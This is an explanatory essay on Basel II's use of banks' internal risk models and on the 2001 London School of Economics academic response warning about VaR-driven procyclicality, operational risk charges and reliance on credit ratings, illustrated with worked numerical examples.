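# Early academic warnings against Basel II's internal models and why regulators discounted them

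## How Basel II let banks calculate capital from their own risk models

Basel II is an international agreement on how much capital banks must have. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors from leading industrial countries, published it in June 2004. Its most contested feature let large banks, with their supervisors' approval, calculate part of their capital requirements using internal models, which are risk models that the banks built and ran themselves. Academics objected while the Committee was still drafting the rules. They warned that the rules would make markets less stable, strengthen booms and deepen recessions, and invite banks to understate their risks. The most prominent objection came from seven academics and practitioners in a London School of Economics response dated 31 May 2001, seven years before the 2008 crisis.

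The objections presuppose some knowledge of the earlier rules, which the Committee set out to replace because supervisors were losing faith in them.

### What bank capital is for

A bank funds its loans mostly with borrowed money, chiefly deposits. The rest is capital, which is money shareholders put in plus profits the bank has kept. Suppose a bank has lent out 100, of which 92 came from depositors and 8 from shareholders. If loans worth 5 go bad, the shareholders' stake shrinks to 3 and the bank can still repay depositors in full. If loans worth 10 go bad, the shareholders have nothing left and the bank cannot repay everyone. Capital is funding that nobody can demand back, and the bank lends it out like its other funding rather than keeping it as cash in a vault.

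Without a legal minimum, shareholders may well choose less capital than the public would like. Weber (2010), in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy*, a law-review article about internal models, describes two ways a bank failure harms other people. Taxpayers pay when a government rescues the bank, and the damage can spread through the financial system to the wider economy. A legal minimum makes shareholders carry more of the loss themselves. It also works as a tax on risky business, provided that the minimum rises with the risk. Meeting that condition requires somebody to measure the risk, which is the source of most of the trouble.

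### The 1988 agreement and its five weights

The Basel Committee's first capital agreement was *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), now usually called Basel I. It aimed to make international banks sounder and to reduce the advantage that banks in countries with lenient rules had over their competitors. The agreement had no legal force of its own, so countries had to write it into their national rules. More than 100 had done so by 2001.

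The method needs only multiplication. Every asset has a risk weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%. A bank multiplies each asset by its weight and adds up the results, and the sum is its risk-weighted assets. From the end of 1992, an international bank's capital had to come to at least 8% of that sum. At least half of the capital had to be shareholders' equity and published reserves; the remainder could include weaker material, such as long-term debt that ranks behind the bank's other debts. For a single asset the rule comes down to

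capital requirement = amount × risk weight × 8%

so that a loan of 100 to a company, with its 100% weight, requires capital of 100 × 100% × 8% = 8. Other assets needed less. (The OECD, in the table, is a group of mostly rich countries.)

| Asset of 100 | Risk weight | Capital requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to a company | 100% | 8 |
| Mortgage on a home | 50% | 4 |
| Loan to a bank in an OECD country | 20% | 1.6 |
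| Loan to the government of an OECD country | 0% | 0 |

Regulators could have used a simpler rule, now called the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores the weights. The Basle Committee preferred weights partly because a plain ratio requires as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a struggling shipyard, which discourages banks from keeping safe assets that they can sell quickly. Weights also made it easier to count commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet, such as guarantees.

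Among large banks in the countries that wrote the agreement, the average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, according to *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review the Committee had commissioned. Jackson and her colleagues could not say how much of the increase came from the rule and how much from investors, who could now compare banks more easily. They also found that banks were learning to raise the ratio without becoming any safer.

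### How banks got around the weights

Loans to private companies all carried the same 100% risk weight, however creditworthy the borrower was. The simplest way for a bank to exploit this was to replace good borrowers with weaker ones. Weaker companies paid more interest, and the bank needed 8 of capital per 100 lent in either case, so its profit per unit of capital rose. Its risk also rose, but its reported capital ratio did not change.

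Securitisation offered more. A bank sells loans to a legally separate company, a "special purpose vehicle", which raises the money by selling securities to investors. In principle this also transfers the risk, but the bank often agreed to bear the first losses so that the securities would earn a high credit rating. Jackson and colleagues worked through an example of a bank with 200 in loans and 24 in capital, including loan-loss reserves.

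| What the bank does | Risk it keeps on the loans concerned | Reported capital ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 200 of loans | All | 12.0% |
| Sells 40 of loans outright | None | 15.0% |
| Sells 42 of loans and lends the vehicle 2 | Nearly all | 13.9% |
| Lets the vehicle make 42 of loans itself and lends it 2 | Nearly all | 15.0% |

When the bank sells 42 of loans in this way, investors put up 40 and the bank lends the vehicle the other 2, which is repaid last. Good loans seldom lose as much as 2 in 42, so the investors' 40 is nearly safe and the bank bears almost the same risk as before. Yet its capital requirement for these loans drops from 3.36 (8% of 42) to 2, the most it can lose on its loan to the vehicle. If the vehicle makes the loans itself, the bank has never owned them, and the rules treat its 2 as ordinary lending. The requirement is then 8% of 2, or 0.16. The resulting ratio,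 15%, is the same as that of a bank that has really disposed of the risk, so a supervisor could not tell the two banks apart from their reports.

Banks gained most from using the technique on high-quality loans, because for those the 8% requirement was furthest above what the bank itself considered prudent. They therefore tended to shed their best loans and keep the weaker ones. Banks also used smaller dodges, such as shortening loans. A 13-month loan to a bank outside the OECD had a risk weight of 100%, while an 11-month loan had a weight of 20%, and Jackson and colleagues saw signs that lending had moved towards shorter terms.

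By March 1998 the ten largest American bank holding companies had more than $200 billion of such securities outstanding, excluding mortgages, equal on average to about a quarter of their loans. Banks securitised loans partly to avoid capital requirements, but also to borrow more cheaply or to spread their sources of funding. Jackson and colleagues found no reliable evidence either way on whether capital requirements had made banks take more risk overall. They were more confident that the capital ratio was becoming less meaningful for some banks.

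Supervisors therefore came to want risk-sensitive rules for their own reasons as well as because banks asked for them. Banks saw the 8% capital requirement on a first-class corporate loan as a tax, and supervisors could no longer interpret the number. Tying the requirement for each loan to its actual risk would lower the tax on good loans and reduce the reward for moving them off the books. In *Issues for the Basle Accord* (1998), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York pressed for an urgent, full-scale review, with the new models of credit risk as the catalyst for a complete rethinking. Alan Greenspan (1998), then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said in his speech *The Role of Capital in Optimal Banking Supervision and Regulation* that nobody favoured complexity in regulation, but that capital rules would have to evolve along with the banks. The BIS Review (1998) reprinted the speech.

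### The case for using the banks' own models

Regulators could have made the rules risk-sensitive without using the banks' own models, by drawing up a longer list of risk weights. The argument for using the models began from the fact that large banks already had better tools for measuring risk than their supervisors. In the late 1970s, the American bank Bankers Trust developed a way to charge each transaction for the capital that its risks tied up, according to *Basel III C*, a Yale case study by McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick (2014). In 1994, J.P. Morgan released RiskMetrics, a method for measuring trading risk, along with the data needed to run it, and many other banks built on the method.

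Supporters of internal models argued that a bank knows its own positions and borrowers, which in the 1990s were changing faster than any official could follow. Weber describes the models as an attempt to close this information gap. Supporters also worried that a bank that had to satisfy a crude official formula might neglect its own risk management, or run separate systems for the regulator and for itself. McNamara and colleagues trace this worry to the Committee's 1995 papers. Finally, because models usually produced lower capital requirements than the official formulas, permission to use them was a reward supervisors could offer to banks that invested in measuring risk properly.

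Another argument for using models was that rules are hard to write for a complicated world and go out of date when it changes. Ward (2002), in *The Supervisory Approach*, called these the two serious defects of rules and observed that opinion had moved towards relying on banks' own risk estimates and on supervisors who check how a bank manages its risks. Ward was a critic of Basel II, so the summary shows that even opponents of the models recognised a respectable case for them.

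### Value-at-Risk and the amendment of 1996

The Committee had already tried the idea on trading. The 1988 agreement dealt mainly with the risk that borrowers default, but a bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies can also lose money when prices move. In April 1993 the Committee proposed standard capital charges for this market risk. The banks asked to use their own models instead. The Committee agreed in a new proposal in April 1995 and settled the details in January 1996, as the Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) explains.

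These models calculate Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio is expected not to exceed with a given probability over a given period. One simple method is to take today's portfolio and calculate what it would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days. If it would have lost more than 2 million on exactly five of those days, or 1% of them, the one-day VaR at 99% is 2 million. The bank expects to lose no more than that on 99 days out of 100. VaR does not measure how much it might lose on the remaining day. RiskMetrics instead calculated VaR from estimates of how strongly each price fluctuates and how closely prices move together, but the result means the same thing.

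The amendment fixed the main settings. Banks had to calculate VaR every day, at 99%, for a price shock equal to ten days of trading, from at least one year of data. They could get from one day to ten by multiplying by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which turns the 2 million of the example into 6.3 million. The capital requirement was then the higher of two numbers:

- the previous day's VaR
- three times the average VaR of the last 60 business days

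If the example bank's VaR had been steady for 60 days, it would need 3 × 6.3, or about 19 million.

Several banks complained that a multiplier of three was too high, and some said that their models were accurate enough to need none. The Committee kept it, replying that extreme price movements are more common than many models assume and that the past is not always a good guide. But it gave way on the 1995 proposal's requirement that banks add up their VaR for shares, interest rates, currencies and commodities as if the worst could happen in all four at once. The final version let banks assume that gains in one would partly offset losses in another, as they had in the data, if the supervisor found the bank's method for measuring such correlations sound.

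A bank needed its supervisor's explicit approval to use a model. It also had to test the model by comparing each day's VaR with that day's actual profit or loss. At a 99% confidence level, losses would be expected to exceed VaR on two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. A bank whose losses exceeded VaR too often was given a multiplier above three.

The amendment also created a gap between the capital required for loans and for tradable debt. Jackson and colleagues pointed out that a three-month loan to a first-class company required 8% in capital, while the same company's three-month commercial paper (a tradable IOU), held in the trading account, required 0.25% for the risk specific to that company under the standard charges. This gave supervisors another reason to revise the rules for loans.

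### Three pillars and a ladder of methods

Loans are harder to model than trading positions. Share prices change every day and leave a long record, but most companies never default, and their loans seldom have a market price. When J.P. Morgan released a credit risk model in 1997, it acknowledged that the model had to construct what nobody could observe directly. The Committee was therefore more cautious about modelling loans. According to Hall (2004), in *Basel II*, its first proposal for a new agreement, in June 1999, raised the possibility of letting the more sophisticated banks use their internal credit ratings, but left full models of a loan portfolio for some future date.

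The second proposal, of January 2001, contained the system that the critics attacked. The press release for it, the Basel Committee's *The New Basel Capital Accord* (2001), describes three "pillars". The first is the minimum capital requirement, which now covered operational risk (such as fraud and failed computer systems) as well as credit and market risk. The second is supervisory review, in which supervisors examine how a bank assesses its own need for capital and intervene if they find the assessment inadequate. The third is disclosure, so that investors can judge a bank's risks and put pressure on careless banks.

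Under the first pillar, banks could choose among several methods for credit risk, depending on their skill and their supervisor's approval. The simplest, the standardised approach, weighted each loan by the borrower's rating from an agency such as Standard & Poor's. In the June 1999 version that Hall reproduces, loans to companies with the best ratings had a weight of 20%, those to most other companies 100%, and those to the worst-rated 150%. A company loan of 100, which had required 8 of capital since 1988, would therefore require 1.6, 8 or 12.

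The higher rungs belong to the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. Here the bank's own estimates go into a formula that regulators have fixed. The formula works with three main quantities:

- the probability of default, the estimated chance that the borrower fails to repay within a year
- the loss given default, the share of the debt that the bank will not recover if that happens
- the exposure at default, the amount that the borrower will owe at that moment

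Multiplying the probability of default, the loss given default and the exposure gives the average loss a bank should expect. McNamara and colleagues reprint one set of historical data from J.P. Morgan in which creditors recovered about 51% on ordinary unsecured bonds after a default, so the loss given default was 49%. With a probability of default of 1% and an exposure of 100, the expected loss is 1% × 49% × 100 = 0.49. The regulators' formula uses the same inputs to calculate a capital requirement that should cover losses in much worse years than average.

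How much a bank could decide for itself depended on which approach it used. The Basel Committee's detailed proposal, *The New Basel Capital Accord* (2001), sets out what each approach allowed. The press release has the same title.

| Method | The bank supplies | Others supply | The supervisor approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised approach | Amounts and types of loans | Agencies' credit ratings; the Committee's risk weights | The rating agencies |
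| Foundation IRB approach | Probability of default | Loss given default, exposure at default, the formula | The bank's rating system |
| Advanced IRB approach | Probability of default, loss given default, exposure at default | The formula | The rating system and the bank's methods for the two further estimates |

The IRB approach had no foundation version for loans to households and other retail customers, so a bank using it had to estimate all the inputs for these loans itself.

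A supervisor who authorised the IRB approach approved the system behind the bank's estimates rather than setting them loan by loan. A bank had to show that its ratings separated good borrowers from bad ones, that it had adequate data, that its managers oversaw the ratings and used them in the business, and that it checked its estimates against later outcomes. It was unclear at the time whether supervisors had the staff to judge all this. Even according to the press release, many of them would need more resources.

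William McDonough, who chaired the Basel Committee and ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said the tiered approaches would "motivate banks to improve continuously their risk management capabilities", because banks that managed risk better could use more precise methods. The Committee said it did not intend the new rules to raise or lower the banking system's capital on average, though individual banks' requirements would rise or fall with their risks.

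### From the first proposal to the start

The Committee expected to finish by the end of 2001 and to see the rules in force in 2004. It took much longer:

- June 1999: first proposal
- 16 January 2001: second proposal, with the IRB approach in detail
- 31 May 2001: deadline for comments on the second proposal
- 25 June 2001: the Committee announces a further round of consultation and moves the planned start to 2005
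- April 2003: third proposal
- June 2004: final text of Basel II
- January 2007: the rules begin to apply in the European Union, with the advanced IRB approach available from January 2008
- April 2008: the American version takes effect for the largest banks, which first have to run the old and new calculations side by side

When credit markets seized up in the summer of 2007, most large banks still used the 1988 risk weights to calculate capital for their loans. They calculated much of the capital for their trading with their own VaR models, which had been in use since the late 1990s. The losses that followed tested the trading models directly, but most of the evidence on the IRB approach came later.

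## The 2001 consultation and the response from the London School of Economics

The Basel Committee gave outsiders until 31 May 2001 to comment on its second proposal. It promised to publish the letters on its website, except any marked confidential, so readers can still see who wrote. The joint committee of the German banking associations sent 150 pages, and the London School of Economics (LSE) sent a 17-page letter.

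### A conference and seven authors

On 16 May 2001 the LSE's Financial Markets Group and Centre for Economic Performance held a conference on the proposal. On 31 May Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) sent the Committee *An Academic Response to Basel II*, with objections that came mostly from comments made at the conference.

Jón Daníelsson, an LSE economist and the group's contact, had tested how well banks' models could forecast market losses. Paul Embrechts, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, studied the statistics of rare and extreme losses. Hyun Song Shin, an economic theorist at the LSE, had written with Stephen Morris about what happens when many traders manage their risks at the same time. Charles Goodhart, a monetary economist, had sat on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee until the year before. Olivier Renault, who specialised in credit risk, and Felix Muennich also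 worked at the Financial Markets Group. Con Keating was from the Finance Development Centre. All seven signed in a personal capacity.

They made five main claims:

- Market participants create risk by reacting to one another, and rules based on VaR can cause crashes that would not otherwise happen.
- Statistical models forecast risk badly, above all the risk that different assets fall together, and the Committee had chosen poor measures although better ones existed.
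- Rating agencies contradict one another about the same borrower, nobody regulates them, and outsiders can hardly check their work.
- Nobody could model operational risk with the data and technology of the time, and nobody had made a convincing case for regulating it.
- Financial regulation is procyclical by nature, and the proposal would make it considerably more so.

*An Academic Response to Basel II* supported much of the proposal. It said the new rules would go a long way towards repairing those of 1988, and it welcomed the more risk-sensitive requirements, the attention to techniques for reducing risk, and the emphasis on supervision and market discipline. It also called letting banks assess their own risks beneficial in principle, but warned that banks with similar models might all act alike in a crisis.

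Daníelsson and colleagues had mixed feelings about supervisory review, the second pillar. A supervisor with some discretion could avoid forcing every bank to raise capital or sell assets in a crisis, but could also use that discretion to favor domestic banks. They noted that Britain already enforced the 1988 rules more flexibly than some continental countries, while American law ruled out any relaxation. They also doubted that supervisors could keep up with the banks. Banks had hired teams of statisticians, and the new credit risk models were far more complex than the trading models supervisors had learned to check. Large, rich countries might train enough supervisors, but poorer ones probably would not.

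*An Academic Response to Basel II* criticised the concepts in the proposal rather than the details of implementation, because that was where academics had something to add. It did not ask whether governments should regulate banks at all, or what kind of regulation would be best, since that "would lead us too far astray". This kept the paper short, but an official who accepted every argument in it would have known that VaR was a poor foundation and still have had no complete alternative to propose. The paper suggested parts of one, such as better statistical methods for extreme losses, but its main request was that the Committee should "reconsider before it is too late".

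Other academics proposed alternatives. Alistair Milne, who sent the Committee his own letter, wanted minimum capital requirements that did not vary with risk. Banks would set their own risk-sensitive targets above the minimum, and healthy banks with effective risk management would earn generous reductions in their required capital. In *Minimum capital requirements and the design of the new Basel Accord* (2001), Milne accepted that risk-sensitive minimums would use capital more efficiently, but thought they would be costly to enforce and might well make banking crises more severe.

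### Who wrote to the Committee

The Basel Committee's list of published comments has 259 entries, if each respondent counts once however many files it sent.

| Respondents | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 47 | 18% |
| Associations of banks | 42 | 16% |
| Central banks, supervisors, ministries and international bodies | 56 | 22% |
| Academics and academic groups | 12 | 5% |
| Others | 102 | 39% |

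The "others" include insurers, rating agencies, accountants, fund managers, consultants, software companies, leasing and property associations, and a few private individuals. Some entries, such as trade bodies that represent both banks and other firms, could go in a different row, but academics would be a small minority under any reasonable sorting.

Besides the LSE group and Milne, the academic respondents were:

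- Edward Altman and Anthony Saunders of New York University
- Theodore Barnhill and K. Gleason
- Lawrence J. White
- the Institute of Development Studies at the University of Sussex
- the Mercatus Center at George Mason University
- Southern Connecticut State University
- the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, and a Latin American committee of the same kind
- Stefan Jaschke
- Carlo Acerbi and Dirk Tasche, whose entry also gives the name of a bank, Abaxbank

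Some of them had tried before. Altman and Saunders (2001), in *Credit Ratings and the BIS Reform Agenda*, revised a critique they had already submitted to the Bank for International Settlements, which houses the Committee's secretariat.

The "end-June" date beside the LSE entry in the list is probably when the Committee's staff posted the letter. Apart from a few ranges, the list uses only five dates (1, 6, 7 and 12 June, and "end-June"). All of them fall after the 31 May deadline, although some of the 259 respondents must have been early. According to *Bank regulators to publish Basle II comments on June 1*, a trade press report, the Committee planned to start posting the day after the deadline. The New York Clearing House's letter, in *The Proposed New Basel Capital Accord* (2001), is dated 31 May but listed under 6 June. The Committee did not explain its dates, and a few letters labelled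 "end-June" really were late, including one from the American Bankers Association, which had announced that it would not finish before the middle of June. The label therefore does not show that the LSE group was late, or whether the Committee's members had read the response by 25 June, when they announced their first decisions.

### What the Committee changed on 25 June

The Basel Committee's *Update on the New Basel Capital Accord* (2001) appeared 25 days after the deadline for comments. In it, the Committee said that it had received more than 250 comments and would review them all. It remained committed to the three pillars and to risk-sensitive requirements, and pointed to the support both had received. It repeated that the average bank should need as much capital under the new standardised approach as before, and that lower requirements should give banks an incentive to move up to the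 IRB approach.

They also announced four changes. Capital requirements under the foundation IRB approach would probably fall for both corporate and retail loans. The operational risk charge would shrink. Loans to small and medium-sized businesses would probably need less capital than the January text required. Finally, they would publish another full draft for comment and delay the start to 2005.

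Banks had asked for most of this. GlobalCapital's *Not So Fast, Banks Tell Basel On Risk Capital Plan* reported that on 16 May, the day of the LSE conference, the American Bankers Association and its counterparts in Canada, the European Union and Japan had jointly written to the Committee to ask for the missing parts of the proposal by August and reasonable time to comment after that. The Bond Market Association thought it might be impossible to finish by the end of 2001. Norman Nelson, general counsel of the New York Clearing House, said that banks were eager for more risk-sensitive rules but that most of the Clearing House's members expected the plan to raise their requirements.

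The pressure over small businesses was strongest in Germany. The German federations of industry, chambers of commerce and skilled trades all wrote letters, as did the economics minister of Baden-Württemberg. McDonough, the Committee's chairman, travelled to Cologne in April 2002 to reassure an audience of entrepreneurs in his speech *Bank Supervision and Credit Standards under Basel II* (McDonough, 2002). The issue then became a theme of that year's German election. In an account reproduced by European Sources Online, McDonough recalled telling both candidates for chancellor that he believed in the country's small firms "even more than they did".

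Correcting the formula downwards was consistent with the Committee's own aim, not just a concession to the industry. Its members had promised in January that average capital would stay the same, and they now had evidence that their formula would raise it. Young (2010), in *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, a doctoral thesis on industry lobbying over Basel II, found that the industry had real influence in several cases, but that this influence depended on a fragile combination of conditions.

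Still, all three changes to the requirements were reductions, and no decision dealt with endogenous risk, the quality of VaR or procyclicality. That alone proves little, because 25 days is a short time to rethink a theory of risk. By September the Basel Committee had more definite plans, and in its *Update on work on the New Basel Capital Accord* (2001) it promised working papers on operational risk, disclosure, securitisation and specialised lending, such as project finance. The industry wanted answers on these topics, though the list was not meant to be complete.

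The extra round of consultation gave the LSE authors some of the time they had asked for. Unusually, they also agreed with many banks on operational risk.

### Operational risk: the objection that banks shared

The January 2001 proposal contained the first international capital requirement for operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The Committee wanted the charge to make up about 20% of a bank's minimum capital. It based this figure on a survey of some large banks, which usually reported assigning about a fifth of their capital to operational risk. In *Operational Risk*, published that September, Goodhart (2001) pointed out that each bank had probably defined the risk in its own way.

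Banks could calculate the charge by one of three methods. The simplest took a percentage of a single indicator, such as gross income. A finer version did this separately for each line of business, such as retail banking or asset management. Under the most advanced version, banks used their own records of past losses:

capital charge = γ × exposure × probability of a loss event × loss given the event

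Suppose a bank handles payments worth 10 billion a year, 0.02% of that value goes wrong, and the bank loses a tenth of the amount affected. The expected loss is 10 billion × 0.0002 × 0.1 = 200,000. Supervisors would fix γ (gamma), a multiplier that scales this expected loss up to an amount large enough to cover a very bad year. If they chose 10, the charge would be 2 million.

Daníelsson and colleagues thought that banks could not estimate the probabilities of operational losses, because usable databases of these losses did not yet exist. Even good databases would be hard to work with, because the losses that matter are rare and enormous, and depend on many features of the economy and the firm. Some losses, such as the eventual cost of a lawsuit, cannot be valued when they occur.

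Goodhart explained the difficulty with examples. Banks have plenty of data on card fraud and clerical errors, but these seldom threaten a bank. They have only a handful of cases like that of Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore who lost £860 million betting on Japanese share prices in 1995 and made his employer, Barings, insolvent. That is too few for anyone to estimate how often such losses occur. The Committee conceded much of this in its own document. It described the existing databases as biased and incomplete, and said that in comparing business lines "any analysis is bound to be very subjective".

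The authors' more basic objection was that the charge served no purpose. In their view, capital rules exist to stop one bank's failure from spreading to others. Losses on loans or securities can spread because many banks own similar ones. They argued that a fraud is usually confined to one firm, whose shareholders, managers and bondholders bear the cost. Goodhart added that when Barings fell, depositors at other banks had no reason to run, because nobody could tell which bank, if any, employed another trader like Leeson. He accepted that a single very large failure can disturb markets far away, as Barings' had done to the futures market in Osaka.

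The LSE group suspected that the Committee had proposed the charge to replace capital that would disappear once banks moved to the IRB approach. Goodhart called it partly "just a smoke-screen" for such a capital add-on. If regulators wanted to keep total capital up, he wrote, they should say so and use a simple add-on "without all the bureaucratic paraphernalia". He added that, to reduce fraud, they should look at how banks paid their staff.

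There is good evidence for the suspicion. American Banker's *Making Basel Better*, a newspaper report from July 2001, described many supervisors as seeing a trade in which banks would get more freedom in return for more capital. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, itself part of the regulatory system, wrote in their comment letter that the operational risk charge seemed to come partly from a fear that some banks would otherwise have too little capital. That fear was a respectable reason for an extra requirement, but it had little to do with measuring operational risk, and a simpler rule would have addressed it better.

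Banks attacked the same proposal for different reasons. First Union, a large American bank, calculated that it would need $3.2 billion of capital for operational risk, four to five times what it set aside, and guessed that banks had included ordinary business risk when they answered the Committee's survey. Bank One complained that required capital would rise although risk had not. State Street, Mellon and other large banks formed a coalition, the Financial Guardian Group, solely to oppose the operational risk charge. They wanted supervisors to judge the risk bank by bank under the second pillar. McDonough refused, and said on 20 June that he and the Committee had "a strong belief" that operational risk belonged among the minimum requirements.

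After the consultation, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Treatment of Operational Risk* (2001), published on 28 September, continued to develop a minimum requirement, but *Basel cuts op risk charge benchmark to 12%* reported that the benchmark had fallen from 20% to 12% of minimum capital. The article gave the attacks of 11 September as an example of the hazards that the charge was meant to cover. PLANSPONSOR's *Basel Committee Backs Off Capital Standard Proposal* (2001) attributed the cut to protests from the banking industry and reported that the Committee had also greatly reduced the information banks would have to publish, in view of the cost. The LSE response also expressed doubts about disclosure, but for an unrelated reason, because banks that all see the same information may all react in the same way.

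The academics and the banks had both opposed the operational risk charge, but only their criticism of its size succeeded. The final text of 2004 still let banks with approval use their own models to estimate the level of annual operational losses they should exceed only once in a thousand years, even though few banks had even ten years of good data.

Events eventually vindicated the critics on this point. In 2016 the Committee proposed abolishing internal models for operational risk because they were complex and banks' methods differed so much that nobody could compare the results. It confirmed the decision in December 2017. The replacement is a standard formula based mainly on a bank's income, to which national supervisors may add an adjustment for past losses. This resembles the plain add-on that Goodhart had preferred in 2001. But regulators never accepted the claim that operational risk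 needed no capital.

Later losses supported the regulators' decision to keep a capital charge for operational risk. The largest operational losses after the 2008 crisis came from misconduct, much of it common to many banks. British banks and other lenders repaid customers about £38 billion for improperly sold payment protection insurance. JPMorgan agreed in 2013 to pay $13 billion to settle American claims that mostly concerned mortgages and mortgage securities, and Bank of America agreed in 2014 to pay $16.65 billion over similar claims. Several banks paid fines for manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. These firms had copied one another's products and responded to the same incentives, so their losses arrived together. "An Academic Response to Basel II" had assumed that only credit and market losses would do so.

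Goodhart's own paper contained hints of the problem. He reproduced a list of 21 well-known operational losses from the magazine *Euromoney*. Two of them, a dispute over interest-rate swaps with British local authorities and a Japanese bribery scandal, involved several firms at once. A third was at the German bank Herstatt, which failed in 1974 after losing money on currencies. The authorities closed it during the business day, when other banks had already paid it German marks and were waiting for dollars in return. The disruption led central bankers to set up the Basel Committee soon afterwards.

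Part of the argument still holds. The misconduct payments fell mainly on shareholders, over several years, and did not set off a chain of bank failures. This may support the view that such losses seldom spread, or it may show that banks by then had enough capital to absorb them, which was the purpose of the charge.

### Credit ratings before and after 2008

Daníelsson and colleagues objected to the use of credit ratings in the standardised approach, which most banks would use at first. They agreed that risk weights based on ratings were better than a single weight for every company, provided that companies had ratings and that the ratings reflected risk. In the American S&P 500 share index, 94% of companies had ratings, compared with only 53% of the 30 companies in Germany's main index, which were the country's largest.

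The gap gave weak companies a perverse incentive to stay unrated. Companies without a rating kept the old 100% weight, so a bank needed 50% more capital to lend to a weak company with a very poor rating than to lend to the same company with no rating. The company could therefore expect to borrow more cheaply without one. Moody's already sold confidential forecasts of the rating a company would get, so a company could learn its likely rating before deciding whether to be rated. The authors recognized that compulsory ratings would be expensive for small firms, but asked why large borrowers should not have to be rated.

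They also doubted the ratings themselves. Agencies often disagreed about the same company, so borrowers might shop around for the most favourable rating. Ratings also lagged behind events, because agencies relied on company accounts, could not monitor every borrower continuously, and avoided changes that they might soon have to reverse. It was unclear whether a rating measured only the chance of default or also the size of the loss. The paper suggested using market prices, which change as soon as investors learn something.

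Ratings did lag in 2008. Lehman Brothers still had investment-grade ratings, in the single-A range, when it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The insurer AIG had double-A ratings until the same day, and the Federal Reserve rescued it the next day. Market prices had signalled trouble at both firms well before. But market prices are an awkward basis for capital requirements because they swing more than ratings do and would make the requirements swing with them. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own concern about procyclicality.

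Ratings failed worst on mortgage securities, which *An Academic Response to Basel II* had not discussed. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis. Many observers blamed the practice of letting issuers choose and pay the agencies. The paper had raised concerns about borrowers shopping for ratings, but it had not mentioned fees. Ratings of ordinary companies, which the paper had criticised, did better. Even during the crisis, companies with low ratings defaulted far more often than companies with high ones.

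Large banks had barely begun to use Basel II, so most of the damage did not come through it. But in November 2001 American regulators had already changed their version of the 1988 rules to use ratings for securitised loans. A mortgage security with a top rating then had a weight of 20%, against 50% for an ordinary mortgage, so a rating agency's mistake directly affected how much capital the bank had. Daníelsson and colleagues had warned of a very similar problem, though with a different rule.

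American regulators began to register and inspect the rating agencies in 2007, and the European Union adopted its own law in 2009. In 2010 Congress ordered American regulators to remove ratings from their rules. The Committee later proposed to replace ratings in the standardised approach with other indicators of a borrower's risk. The consultancy Risk Control, in *Response to BCBS Consultation on Revised Credit Risk SA*, saw arguments for relying less on ratings but doubted that the Committee had set the new weights correctly. The Committee's final rules of December 2017 still let banks use ratings in countries that permit it, but also require the banks to examine the borrower's risk themselves.

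## The warning that shared risk models would deepen market crashes

The LSE group's first objection was harder to answer than the complaints about operational risk and credit ratings, which better data might have resolved. This objection applied even to a bank whose model had described the past perfectly. When prices fall, the model's estimate of risk rises and the bank sells. If many banks sell together, prices fall further. Economists call this endogenous risk, meaning risk that market participants create or amplify by reacting to it.

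### How a small loss becomes a large sale

Daníelsson and colleagues compared risk models with weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather. Daníelsson (2003), in *On the Feasibility of Risk Based Regulation*, added that rain doesn't become more likely when everyone who has heard the forecast carries an umbrella. But when banks hear that markets have become riskier and sell, they make markets riskier. This hardly matters on an ordinary day, when some traders buy while others sell, but in a crisis they all want to do the same thing.

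Take a bank that owns 100 of securities, which it has funded with 90 of debt and 10 of equity. It must keep its 99% VaR no higher than its equity. If price changes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the bank should lose more than 2.33 times the volatility only 1% of the time. Volatility here means the standard deviation of price changes over the period that the VaR covers. The bank can therefore hold at most

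equity ÷ (2.33 × volatility)

With volatility at 4.29%, that comes to 10 ÷ 10% = 100, so the bank is exactly at its limit. Prices then fall by 2% and volatility rises to 5%. The last row of the table assumes that the bank sells what it must, and that similar sales by other banks push prices down another 4% and volatility up to 6%.

| | Equity | Volatility | Securities held | Securities allowed | Bank must sell |
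|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 4.29% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| After prices fall 2% | 8 | 5% | 98 | 69 | 29 |
| After prices fall another 4% | 5.3 | 6% | 66 | 38 | 28 |

A loss of 2 has forced a sale of 29. Most of that sale, 18, would have been necessary even if volatility had stayed the same, because 8 of equity would then support only 80 of securities. A plain leverage ratio of 10% would have forced the same 18. The other 11 came from the risk model's response to higher volatility. A bank with enough spare equity would not have had to sell.

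One bank can usually sell 29 without moving the price much. If a hundred banks are at the same limit, they must sell 2,900 between them, and the investors who would normally buy in a falling market may be at their own limits. No bank accounts for the damage that its sales do to the others. The bank's model also fails when the bank most needs it, because its data come from a period when traders disagreed with one another and are a poor guide to a market in which everyone is selling.

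### The simulated economies

The theory behind the warning came from two papers that LSE economists circulated in 2001. In *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, Daníelsson, Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand simulated an economy with and without VaR limits. With the limits, prices were lower and more volatile, and their slumps were deeper and longer, and these effects were sometimes considerable.

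Daníelsson and Zigrand wrote the other paper, *What happens when you regulate risk?*, and explained the model more fully in a later version, *Equilibrium Asset Pricing with Systemic Risk* (2007). In the model, investors who differ in how much they dislike risk trade one safe asset and several risky ones. Some, like banks, have a VaR limit, and others, like hedge funds, have none. The limit mainly restrains the bolder investors, who would otherwise own most of the risky assets. When someone has to sell, the buyer is therefore more likely to be a cautious investor who wants a bigger discount, so each sale moves the price further. Unrelated assets also start to fall together, because an investor at the limit cuts back on all of them.

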